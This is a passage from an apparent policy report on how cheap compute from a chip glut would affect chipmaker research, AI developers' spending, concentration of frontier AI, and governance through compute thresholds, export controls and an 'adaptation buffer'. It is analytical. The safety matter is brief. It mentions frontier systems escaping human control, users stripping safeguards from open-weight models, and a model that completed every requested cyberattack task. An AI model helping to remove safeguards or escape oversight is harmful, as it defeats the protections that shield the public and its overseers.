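Aghion and colleagues found this shape in data on 311 companies listed in London between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. They measured competition by how small an industry's profits were relative to its sales, after subtracting the cost of capital. Because innovation can also affect profits, they also used changes in competition caused by government policy, such as Margaret Thatcher's privatizations, and found a similar curve. Research spending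 followed the same pattern, but too few companies reported it for the result to be statistically significant.

In the British study, innovation peaked in industries where profits were about 5% of sales. Nvidia's operating profit was 63% of revenue in the quarter to October 2025, based on its results. If the same pattern held for Nvidia, more competition would speed up its research, but the study used industry averages and offers little guidance on profits this high.

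### Evidence from Chinese imports

Economists have tested these ideas on the surge in Chinese exports that began in the 1990s. *Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) matched more than 170,000 American patents to 6,081 listed companies. It then compared industries where Chinese imports grew quickly between 1991 and 2007 with industries where they grew slowly.

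American demand can also increase imports, so the study used Chinese exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the part of the increase that came from China's growing ability to supply. It also adjusted for earlier trends, since patenting was already booming in computers and stagnating in chemicals before the Chinese competition.

For each percentage point of the American market that Chinese imports gained, research spending at the affected companies fell by 0.95% and their patents fell by about 1.35%. The average gain was 4.5 points over eight years, which implies about 4% less research spending and 6% fewer patents than without the imports. Universities and governments did not patent less in the same technologies, so a shortage of new ideas is unlikely to explain the decline.

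Companies with low profits or little capital per worker tended to lose the most patents. Johan Hombert and Adrien Matray (2018) found that companies with a large stock of past research suffered less because they could make their products more distinctive. That would favor Nvidia over a maker of standard memory.

*Trade induced technical change?* (Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen, 2016) found the opposite in twelve European countries. Companies facing more Chinese competition patented more, became more productive and used more computers. The strongest test used the end of import quotas on Chinese textiles and clothing after China joined the WTO. The quotas had been set decades earlier, so their removal was unlikely to reflect recent changes in European technology.

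Campbell and Mau (2020), in *On “Trade Induced Technical Change”*, reanalyzed the data and traced the patent result largely to a statistical shortcut. Many companies had no patents in a given year, and the logarithm of zero does not exist, so Bloom and colleagues had added one to every company's count. This distorts percentage changes when the counts are small:

| Textile companies | Patents per company, 2000 | Patents per company, 2005 | Change | Change after adding one |
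|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed to Chinese competition | 0.72 | 0.042 | −94% | −39% |
| Less exposed | 1.97 | 0.11 | −94% | −63% |

Patents fell equally fast whether or not companies were exposed to Chinese competition, mostly because many recent applications were still pending. Adding one to each patent count made the exposed companies look more resilient. Campbell and Mau also found coding errors in a check that should have avoided this problem. After they corrected the errors, Chinese competition had either no significant effect on patents or a negative one, depending on which industry and country differences they adjusted for.

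*A reply to Campbell and Mau* (Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen, 2021) responds that the critique concerns only the patent result, one of nine in the original paper. The others cover productivity, computer use, and the growth and survival of technologically advanced companies. However, patents are closer to research than the other two technology measures, productivity and computer use. The evidence that Chinese competition reduced American innovation is stronger than the evidence that it increased European innovation.

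Chinese exports can also help Western companies by giving them cheaper supplies. Bloom and colleagues estimated this effect separately from competition, but could measure supplies only by industry. Industries that used more Chinese supplies became more productive and used more computers, with no significant change in patents. *Opposing Firm-Level Responses to the China Shock* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2024) measured both effects for individual companies, using French customs records that cover more than 5,000 products. A company that makes women's jackets loses business when China exports more jackets, but it may benefit when China exports more of the polyester it uses.

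When the Chinese share of imports rose by 10 percentage points in the products a company sold, growth in its most valuable patents (those for inventions it tried to protect in Europe, the United States and Japan) was about 9 percentage points lower. A similar rise in the Chinese share of the company's supplies had no significant effect, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large benefit or a large harm.

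The French result suggests that a glut would reduce chipmakers' research more reliably than it would increase AI developers' research. But AI researchers use compute directly in their experiments, whereas a clothing maker doesn't need more polyester to invent a better jacket, so cheaper compute should help AI research more than cheaper supplies helped French manufacturers' research.

The studies also cover ordinary trade between 1991 and 2007, when much of China's advantage came from low wages. In a chip glut, prices could fall much faster, but export controls would keep Chinese companies from matching the best Western products.

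Solar panels, displays and memory are more direct examples. Chinese solar companies patented far more after their cities subsidized production, so research worldwide can grow even if Western companies do less of it. That research may also cover fewer designs. Solyndra, which made panels from a thin film instead of silicon wafers, stopped working on that design when it went bankrupt.

Some companies escaped by changing products. Intel gave up DRAM and concentrated on microprocessors, and the Korean display makers moved to OLED. A company that makes only one kind of chip would find this much harder.

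### A chipmaker's budget after a price collapse

Suppose a chipmaker sells 100 million chips a year at $30 and spends 15% of its revenue on research. Each chip costs $18 to make, including wear on the machines. The company has revenue of $3 billion, a research budget of $450 million and a gross profit of $1.2 billion, from which it pays for research. Then the price falls by a third, to $20:

| Change in chips sold | Revenue (USD million) | Research budget (USD million) | Change in research budget | Gross profit (USD million) |
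|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 300 | −33% | 200 |
| +25% | 2,500 | 375 | −17% | 250 |
| +50% | 3,000 | 450 | 0% | 300 |
| +100% | 4,000 | 600 | +33% | 400 |

The company has to sell 50% more chips to keep its research budget the same. This is hard in a glut because rivals with new factories take part of any growth in demand. If the market grows by 80% but the company's share drops from 50% to 40%, it sells only 44% more chips and its research budget still shrinks by 4%.

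Even if the chipmaker sells twice as many chips, its gross profit doesn't cover its research. It could cover the research by reducing the cost of making each chip to $17, but nothing would be left for office staff, new factories or shareholders.

The share of revenue that companies spend on research varies from year to year. Micron's revenue fell by half in fiscal 2023, from $30.8 billion to $15.5 billion. It lost $5.8 billion that year but spent $3.1 billion on research, the same as the year before. Research budgets also lag behind revenue when sales boom. In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia spent 39% more on research than a year earlier, while its revenue grew 62%.

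The assumption that research spending stays at a fixed percentage of sales is more realistic over longer periods. In the American data, research spending fell roughly in line with sales over eight years. A glut of a year or two may therefore do little harm to research at a company that can borrow, but a lasting one would probably reduce its research spending.

The effect also depends on how profitable the company already was. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so it spent roughly $29 billion making its products in the quarter to October 2026. If it had sold the same products for a third less, its revenue would have been $77 billion and its gross profit $48 billion, still more than four times the operating expenses it expects for the next quarter. Gross profit would cover those expenses unless prices fell by more than about 65%.

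Memory makers can also absorb lower prices for now. A company with CXMT's 85% margin could cut its price by a third and still keep 77% of its revenue after production costs. The danger for Micron and SK Hynix is a glut that lasts for years after prices have returned to earlier levels. By then they may also have spent this year's profits on new factories.

Chinese processors are a smaller threat to Nvidia in the near term. Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter already assumes no data center processor sales in China, so competition from Huawei there can't lower it. Chinese companies would have to win customers abroad to reduce Nvidia's revenue further, and they can't yet meet demand at home.

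### What AI developers would do with the savings

An AI developer could use cheaper compute to raise its profits, lower its prices or do more research. Suppose it spends $10 billion a year on compute, $6 billion of it for research and $4 billion to run models for customers. The price of compute then falls by 20%. The last column uses the earlier assumption that software progress is proportional to research compute to the power of 0.45:

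| Use of the savings | Change in research compute | Change in the pace of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| Investors keep all of it | 0% | 0% |
| Customers get the $0.8 billion saved on running models, and research keeps its $6 billion | +25% | +11% |
| Research gets all of it | +42% | +17% |

The calculation assumes that lower prices don't lead customers to use the models more. If they do, the developer needs extra compute but also earns more revenue.

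How much of the saving from cheaper compute reaches customers depends mainly on competition between developers. In a textbook case, a monopolist whose sales rise by the same amount for each dollar it cuts from its price passes on half of a fall in costs. Competing developers would have to pass on more, because all would receive the same saving and any could use it to undercut the others.

For now, the second row is the most plausible. The leading developers spend heavily on research because they fear falling behind, and cheaper compute doesn't remove that fear. Their investors have also accepted large losses to pay for faster progress. If investors became less patient, a developer might instead use the savings to reduce its losses.

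Companies such as Google and Meta have more freedom because their advertising profits already pay for much of their AI work. They could buy more compute without waiting for a price cut, unless they were limited by memory, electricity or construction. A price collapse would help them more if supply were plentiful than if it were short.

### Losses on existing chips

Companies that bought processors before the collapse would see their equipment suddenly lose value. If a company pays $10 billion for servers and spreads the cost evenly over six years, the servers' book value after two years is about $6.7 billion. If equivalent new servers then cost half as much, the old ones are worth about $3.3 billion.

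This loss does not use up cash, and a developer that trains its own models on the servers can continue as before, although a competitor can now build the same capacity for half the price. American accounting rules require a write-down only if the company no longer expects the equipment to earn back its book value, so a profitable owner might not report the loss immediately.

Companies that borrow to buy processors and rent them out are in more danger. Suppose one owns 20,000 processors that cost $1 billion with their servers and network. It borrowed $800 million at 10% interest, to repay over five years, and rents out the processors for 80% of all hours:

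| Rent per processor-hour | Yearly revenue (USD million) | Running costs (USD million) | Loan payments (USD million) | Cash left (USD million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 561 | 100 | 211 | 250 |
| $3 | 420 | 100 | 211 | 109 |
| $2 | 280 | 100 | 211 | −31 |

The company can't repay its loan once the rent drops below about $2.20. If it goes bankrupt, its lenders can sell the processors cheaply to someone who keeps running them, much as Wolfspeed's factories survived its bankruptcy. Developers would still have the compute, but lenders would probably charge more for the next data center or refuse to finance it.

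Developers can also lose money on processors they have leased. If a developer agrees to rent 50,000 processors for three years at $5 an hour and the market price drops to $3 after a year, it pays $876 million a year more than a new customer would. Over the remaining two years, it has $1.75 billion less to spend on research. Short leases avoid this risk. That was one advantage Anthropic had when it chose not to renew its lease on a similar number of H200s.

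By October 2026, Nvidia had also promised its suppliers $390 billion, up from $279 billion a quarter earlier, according to secwatch.observer. These commitments secure scarce supplies, but Nvidia could lose money on them if its customers cancel orders or the market price of memory falls below what it agreed to pay. If a tenth of the commitments became worthless, the loss would be $39 billion, or about 60% of Nvidia's latest quarterly profit. Nvidia could bear that loss, and it might be able to renegotiate. If it did, its suppliers would lose revenue just as they needed money to pay for new factories.

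### Public money for research

Governments could replace some of the research money that chipmakers lost. Xu gives the usual economic argument for doing so, which is that companies invest too little in research because others benefit from what they learn. He also warns that governments tend to pay too much once they see innovation as a matter of national security.

If Intel and Micron each cut research spending by a third from its 2024 level, replacing the money would cost about $6.6 billion a year. The American research awards of July 2026 totaled only $874 million, and they were not annual payments. The American tax credit for chip factories is a poor substitute for research funding, because a company can build a factory without developing a better manufacturing process to use in it.

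The form of support also matters, because a tax deduction for research spending gives a company little immediate help in a year when it makes no profit, which is when it needs money most. A grant can help even in such a year.

Tariffs can also protect research budgets by keeping chip prices high at home. However, AI developers would then fund the chipmakers' research through higher compute prices, and the chipmakers would not have to spend the extra revenue on research. American computer makers similarly paid more for memory after the 1986 agreement with Japan raised prices.

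Public money could also go to the wrong companies. Rui Xu and Kaiji Gong (2017), whom Autor and colleagues cite, found that Chinese competition shifted American research toward more productive companies. Fully compensating every company hurt by that competition would prevent some of this shift. Jianwei Xu similarly expects lasting protection to weaken the pressure to innovate.

The US government has already intervened to support Intel. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10% in the company for $8.9 billion, using money it had already promised in grants. This sum would cover about six months of Intel's research spending at the 2024 rate.

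## Concentration of frontier development and its effect on safety

A few American companies train the world's most capable AI models. Cheap compute could give them more rivals, and researchers disagree about whether more competition would make AI safer or more dangerous.

### Who uses the compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers. The table's last column divides each estimate by 16 million H100-equivalents, which was roughly the world's operating AI compute at the time, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

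| Developer | H100-equivalents (millions) | 90% range (millions) | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |
| Total | 6.13 | – | 38% |

The world total is based on the assumption that chips start work three months after they are sold. If they take six months, the total falls to about 12 million and the five developers' share rises to about half. Smaller language-model companies, recommendation systems for social media and advertising, and research in fields such as biology probably use much of the rest.

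Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent from companies like these.

The leading developers' share of computing power is probably growing. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the total, and their computing power kept quadrupling each year while the world's tripled, they would have 40% after about two and a half years and roughly 80% after five. They could not outgrow the rest of the industry for much longer than that.

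Having a lot of compute does not guarantee a leading model. In 2026 SpaceXAI agreed to rent Anthropic a data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, around half the compute SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reported that Meta had almost as much compute as Anthropic but was still trying to catch up in May.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The best models that anyone can download are a few months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several estimates of the gap. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also measure it. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight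 Models on Cyber?* tested whether models can find and exploit security flaws and attack simulated networks.

| Evaluator and date | Open-weight model | Abilities tested | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Average of leading models | General | 3 |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average of leading models | General | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
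| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyberattacks | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyberattacks | 6–7 |

These estimates use different tests, so the table doesn't show a trend. AISI's own figures do suggest that the gap in cyber abilities narrowed, since AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released in most of 2025. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, warns that a single number doesn't show which abilities the open models have matched. The estimates also compare release dates, so a company that uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it is three months further ahead than they suggest.

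In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, which ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a popular comparison of chatbots. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took this as a sign that the American lead may have collapsed. But CAISI reported that in government tests of cyber abilities, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was behind the leading American models.

### More leaders or more followers

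Cheaper compute would let the leaders buy more of it too, and few newcomers could afford to keep up. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026. Even at half the price, the same compute would cost about $25 billion, which very few companies could raise.

Pilz and colleagues point out that a leading developer may also gain users and economies of scale that it keeps after rivals match its model. In markets such as financial trading, where models compete directly, even a slightly better model can earn most of the profit.

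A surplus would make big, well-connected clusters available to newcomers, which a price cut during a shortage would not. Established developers sign large contracts early, so in a shortage a newcomer may be unable to rent such a cluster at any reasonable price. If clusters sat idle, a few companies with strong research teams might rent them and reach the frontier.

Most of the additional developers would still be followers. CNAS, a Washington think tank, similarly expected rising costs to leave only a few companies at the frontier, and the cost of training a model of any given capability to fall about a thousandfold in five years. Both trends can continue at once, so the number of companies at the frontier is a poor measure of how many can build a model that was at the frontier two years ago.

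### A model of compute prices and safety

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask how the price of compute affects developers that compete to build a powerful and possibly dangerous AI system. Each developer divides its compute between making the system perform better and making it safer:

p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^−θ

The symbols have these meanings:

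- *p* is the system's performance, and *X_p* is the compute spent on improving it.
- *s* is the system's safety, and *X_s* is the compute spent on that. Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so *s* = 9 means nine chances in ten.
- *B* and *A* measure how productive the developer is at performance and safety work.
- *β* is roughly the percentage by which performance rises when *X_p* rises by 1%. *α* is the same for safety and *X_s*.
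- *θ* is roughly the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by 1% and safety spending stays the same. If *θ* is negative, better performance makes the system safer.

A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. The winner gets a prize unless there is a disaster, in which case every developer suffers a loss. In the basic version of the model, any developer can cause the disaster, and in another version only the winner can.

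Putting the first equation into the second shows what happens when developers buy more compute:

s = (A / B^θ) × X_s^α × X_p^(−θβ)

If a developer multiplies both kinds of spending by *c*, its safety is multiplied by c^(α − θβ). The exponent is negative when *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*. Jensen and colleagues find the same threshold when two identical developers choose their spending strategically. A lower compute price makes a disaster more likely when *θ* is above this threshold and less likely when it is below.

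When *α* and *β* are both 0.5, doubling compute raises performance by 41%, and the threshold for *θ* is 1. The table starts with two developers that each have a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster. It then assumes that cheaper compute leads both to double both kinds of spending:

| θ | Change in each developer's safety odds | Chance that neither causes a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +19% | 84% (up from 81%) |
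| 1 | 0% | 81% |
| 2 | −29% | 75% (down from 81%) |

In the full model, developers would also change how they divide their compute, so the exact percentages would differ.

### When only one developer gets cheap compute

In this model, a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make a disaster arbitrarily unlikely. The other developer can no longer compete, so the subsidized one can stop racing and use its cheap compute for safety. This holds only if developers value performance solely as a way to win. A company that also wants the most powerful system for its own sake might keep spending on performance after its rival has given up.

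Unless *θ* is low, a smaller subsidy instead increases the risk at first, because the subsidized developer improves performance faster than safety while its rival is still in the race.

Jensen and colleagues also tested halving the compute price for one of two developers, the stronger of which gets twice the performance from the same compute. At moderately high values of *θ*, subsidizing only the stronger developer is safest, because a larger lead reduces the pressure to cut corners. At still higher values, subsidizing neither is safest. At low values, subsidizing the weaker developer can be better, at least when either developer could cause the disaster.

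Chinese chip subsidies would most resemble help for the weaker developer. If they made compute cheap only in China, Chinese companies would get closer to the American leaders, which would make the race more dangerous if *θ* is high. The subsidies would have to be enormous to produce the model's safe outcome, in which the other side gives up, because Huawei's 2026 output is worth less than 4% of Nvidia's.

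American subsidies would start from a stronger position but probably would not produce the safe outcome either. A national subsidy usually reaches several companies, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would keep racing each other even if every Chinese developer quit. China could also respond with more subsidies. Compute would then be cheaper in both countries, and the result would again depend mainly on whether *θ* is above the threshold.

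### What the model leaves out

Nobody has measured *θ* for advanced AI. Jensen and colleagues think a significant trade-off between performance and safety is probably more likely than a small one. As an example of the reverse, they note that few people would buy a self-driving car that performs well but is unsafe. For evidence on scaling, they cite a study in which language models became more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they grew. This provides some evidence about *α* and *β* but little about *θ*.

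Most of the analysis covers two developers, and no developer can enter or leave the race. This is a serious gap because the main expected effect of cheap compute is to bring in new developers. If each developer independently had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the total risk would be about 5% with five developers and 18% with twenty. Developers behind the leaders may add less risk than this if their systems are too weak to cause the worst disasters.

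The equations were also too complex to solve exactly. Jensen and colleagues computed the outcome for many combinations of values and checked that their claims held each time, which is weaker than a mathematical proof. The model is most useful as a warning that cheaper compute does not automatically lead to more safety.

### The case for a few developers

Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities, such as help with designing biological weapons, to appear first in the models of the companies that spend the most on compute. A government that oversees these few companies can therefore look for such capabilities before they spread. It could require the companies to test their models and share the results. The companies could also use their best models to build defenses, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before attackers with weaker models discover them.

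Agreements are also easier to reach among a few companies. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt "common limits". Developers would base the limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, and would not cross a limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. Kaplan responded in December by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures. Two companies can exchange data like this within weeks, but thirty companies in ten countries would probably find it much harder.

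However, the exchange has not yet produced a binding agreement. Open-weight developers also limit how long the leaders could usefully pause. If they are six months behind and keep up their pace, they would catch up by the end of a six-month pause. They might take longer, because some of them learn from the leaders' models, which would stop improving during the pause.

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues accept that controlling which AI systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They conclude that society should also prepare to live with widely available AI, since controls on its spread block useful applications as well as harmful ones.

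### The case against concentration

Concentration gives a few executives, and the governments that can pressure them, a great deal of power over a technology that everyone may come to depend on. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) supports using compute to govern AI but lists the centralization of power among the main dangers of doing so. A government that decides who may buy processors could use that authority to protect favored companies or weaken its critics.

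Outsiders also know less about models that only a few companies can examine. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the public cannot see what happens inside these companies. Anthropic now publishes figures on how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it allocates compute. It also plans to give independent evaluators access to internal systems. This could answer much of the objection, but companies can usually withdraw access they have volunteered.

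Researchers can study open-weight models without the developer's permission, and AISI uses them for some of its safety research. Customers also get a version that no company can change or withdraw. Attackers benefit too, because the developer can't monitor how people use the model or cut off someone who misuses it, and users can remove its safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to develop working cyberattacks, even with its safeguards in place.

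Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, object to strategies that depend on keeping powerful models in a few hands. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that governments would need ever more intrusive powers to enforce such limits, perhaps including bans on open-weight models. They compare this with the American government's attempts to restrict encryption software. The government eventually abandoned those attempts, and encryption now protects online banking. They also warn that a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat the strategy and leave society with no other defense prepared.

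Much of the disagreement is about which danger matters most. Having fewer developers would help most if the main danger is a frontier system that escapes human control. It would do less to prevent misuse of abilities that open-weight models already have, and it would make an abuse of power by the leading companies or governments more damaging.

### Why governments can regulate compute

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why compute is easier to regulate than the data and algorithms that also go into AI:

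- Governments can detect it, because a large training cluster needs a big building and a lot of electricity. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts.
- Owners can exclude people from it. Anyone can copy a published algorithm, but only one customer at a time can use a given processor's full capacity.
- Regulators can measure it by counting chips and checking their speed.
- Its supply chain is concentrated. TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only ASML sells.

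These features could help a government see who is training large models, steer compute toward beneficial uses and enforce rules. Sastry and colleagues also warn that better hardware and algorithms could weaken this control, and that restrictions encourage other countries to build their own supply chains.

Cheaper processors need just as much electricity, so a lower price does not by itself make a cluster harder to detect. A run of 10^26 operations on 25,000 H100s would take less than four months and draw about 32 megawatts. But if algorithms become six times more efficient each year, 10^25 operations would give the same performance about 15 months later. Completing that smaller run in the same time would take 2,500 H100s and about 3 megawatts, which is much easier to hide among ordinary data centers.

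Dispersed production would do more to weaken suppliers' ability to exclude customers. If China had surplus processors to export, a customer that American suppliers refused could buy Chinese ones. The Chinese government could still restrict those sales, so compute could still be governed, but only if two rival governments cooperated.

### Training thresholds

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, including those trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Biden administration set a threshold of 10^26 operations in its export rules, which the Trump administration has since dropped. Such thresholds are simple because a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training it.

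Cheaper compute would push more models over any fixed compute threshold. At the 2026 rents used earlier, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $16–27 million, and halving rents would cut that to $8–14 million. Even without a chip glut, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above the EU threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either deal with many models or keep raising the threshold.

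Raising a compute threshold may let dangerous models go uncovered, because algorithmic progress lets developers build more capable models with less compute. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, so a rule at that level would not have covered them. backslashN calls this bad news for proposed international agreements that would monitor only large clusters, since smaller, unmonitored ones might already be enough to train dangerous models.

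Training compute has also become harder to define. According to Epoch AI, pretraining made up 90 to 99% of it when the EU drafted its law. Developers now also spend compute on reinforcement learning, on generating artificial data and on training larger models to teach smaller ones. If a company uses 5 × 10^25 operations to train a teacher and 5 × 10^24 to train its student, the student's own training compute is below the EU threshold, although its abilities depend on both training runs.

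*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using a compute threshold only as a first filter. Crossing it would trigger notification and further tests, and the results would determine which safety measures a model needs. This reduces the burden on harmless models that cross the threshold, but regulators still need another way to find dangerous models below it.

### Reporting rules and export controls

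Sastry and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies to report customers that use large amounts of compute. Such reporting is practical while a few companies own most of the world's processors. After a glut, bankrupt owners might sell their equipment to hundreds of smaller operators, and a developer could divide its work among several of them so that none sees the whole project. The slow connections between sites would make this inefficient for a large training run, but less so for experiments or for running a finished model. Sastry and colleagues also suggest an international register of AI chips, which would help regulators follow processors as they change hands.

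Export controls work by denying a country compute or making it more expensive. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment also slow the growth of China's own chip supply, as SMIC's difficulties show. If China nevertheless built a surplus, American controls on finished processors would lose much of their effect there and in any country willing to buy from China.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues that export controls are more realistic as a way to limit how many organizations can build clusters of hundreds of thousands of processors, since they cannot stop someone from putting eight processors in a basement. Kapoor and Narayanan add that the controls delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most, because people can download open-weight models or pay to use closed ones.

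### The adaptation buffer

Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this time, society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Hospitals and power companies can fix their computer systems, and companies that make DNA to order can screen customers more carefully.

The buffer exists because the cost of any fixed capability falls quickly after a leading developer first achieves it. Toner therefore thinks that trying to keep a dangerous capability scarce forever would be ineffective and require more and more surveillance. She prefers to lengthen the buffer by having developers delay the open release of dangerous capabilities and by improving tests so that they reveal earlier that a capability is coming.

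Cheaper compute would shorten the buffer by different amounts depending on how the capability spreads. In the earlier example, a group with $2 million would wait 31 months until it could afford to train today's $200 million model, or 26 months if the price of compute halved. But the group could probably download a similar model after about six months, so the 31-month wait matters only if nobody releases one.

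The buffer therefore depends mainly on the few companies that release strong open-weight models, most of them now Chinese. If subsidies halved these companies' compute costs while American prices stayed the same, the companies would gain about two and a half months on the frontier by the earlier estimate, shrinking a six-month buffer to about three and a half months. This assumes they spend the savings on training and continue to release their best models, though the subsidies require neither.

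Cheap compute also makes dangerous capabilities less expensive to use after they have spread. In AISI's tests, a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The cheaper models did not always get as far, but an attacker can try many targets and needs only some attempts to succeed. Epoch AI reported that by October 2026, GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000 per attack, before users had received the update.

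Defenders can use cheap compute too, and they often have better access to the systems they protect. But a hospital may take months to replace vulnerable software after someone finds a flaw, while an attacker can exploit it the same day. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to pay for security testing at hospitals, schools and small public agencies now, because this would help whichever model attackers use.

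Toner acknowledges that these preparations may not be enough, since several dangerous capabilities could arrive at once, or progress could be so fast that the buffer is too short to use. She is also less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves.
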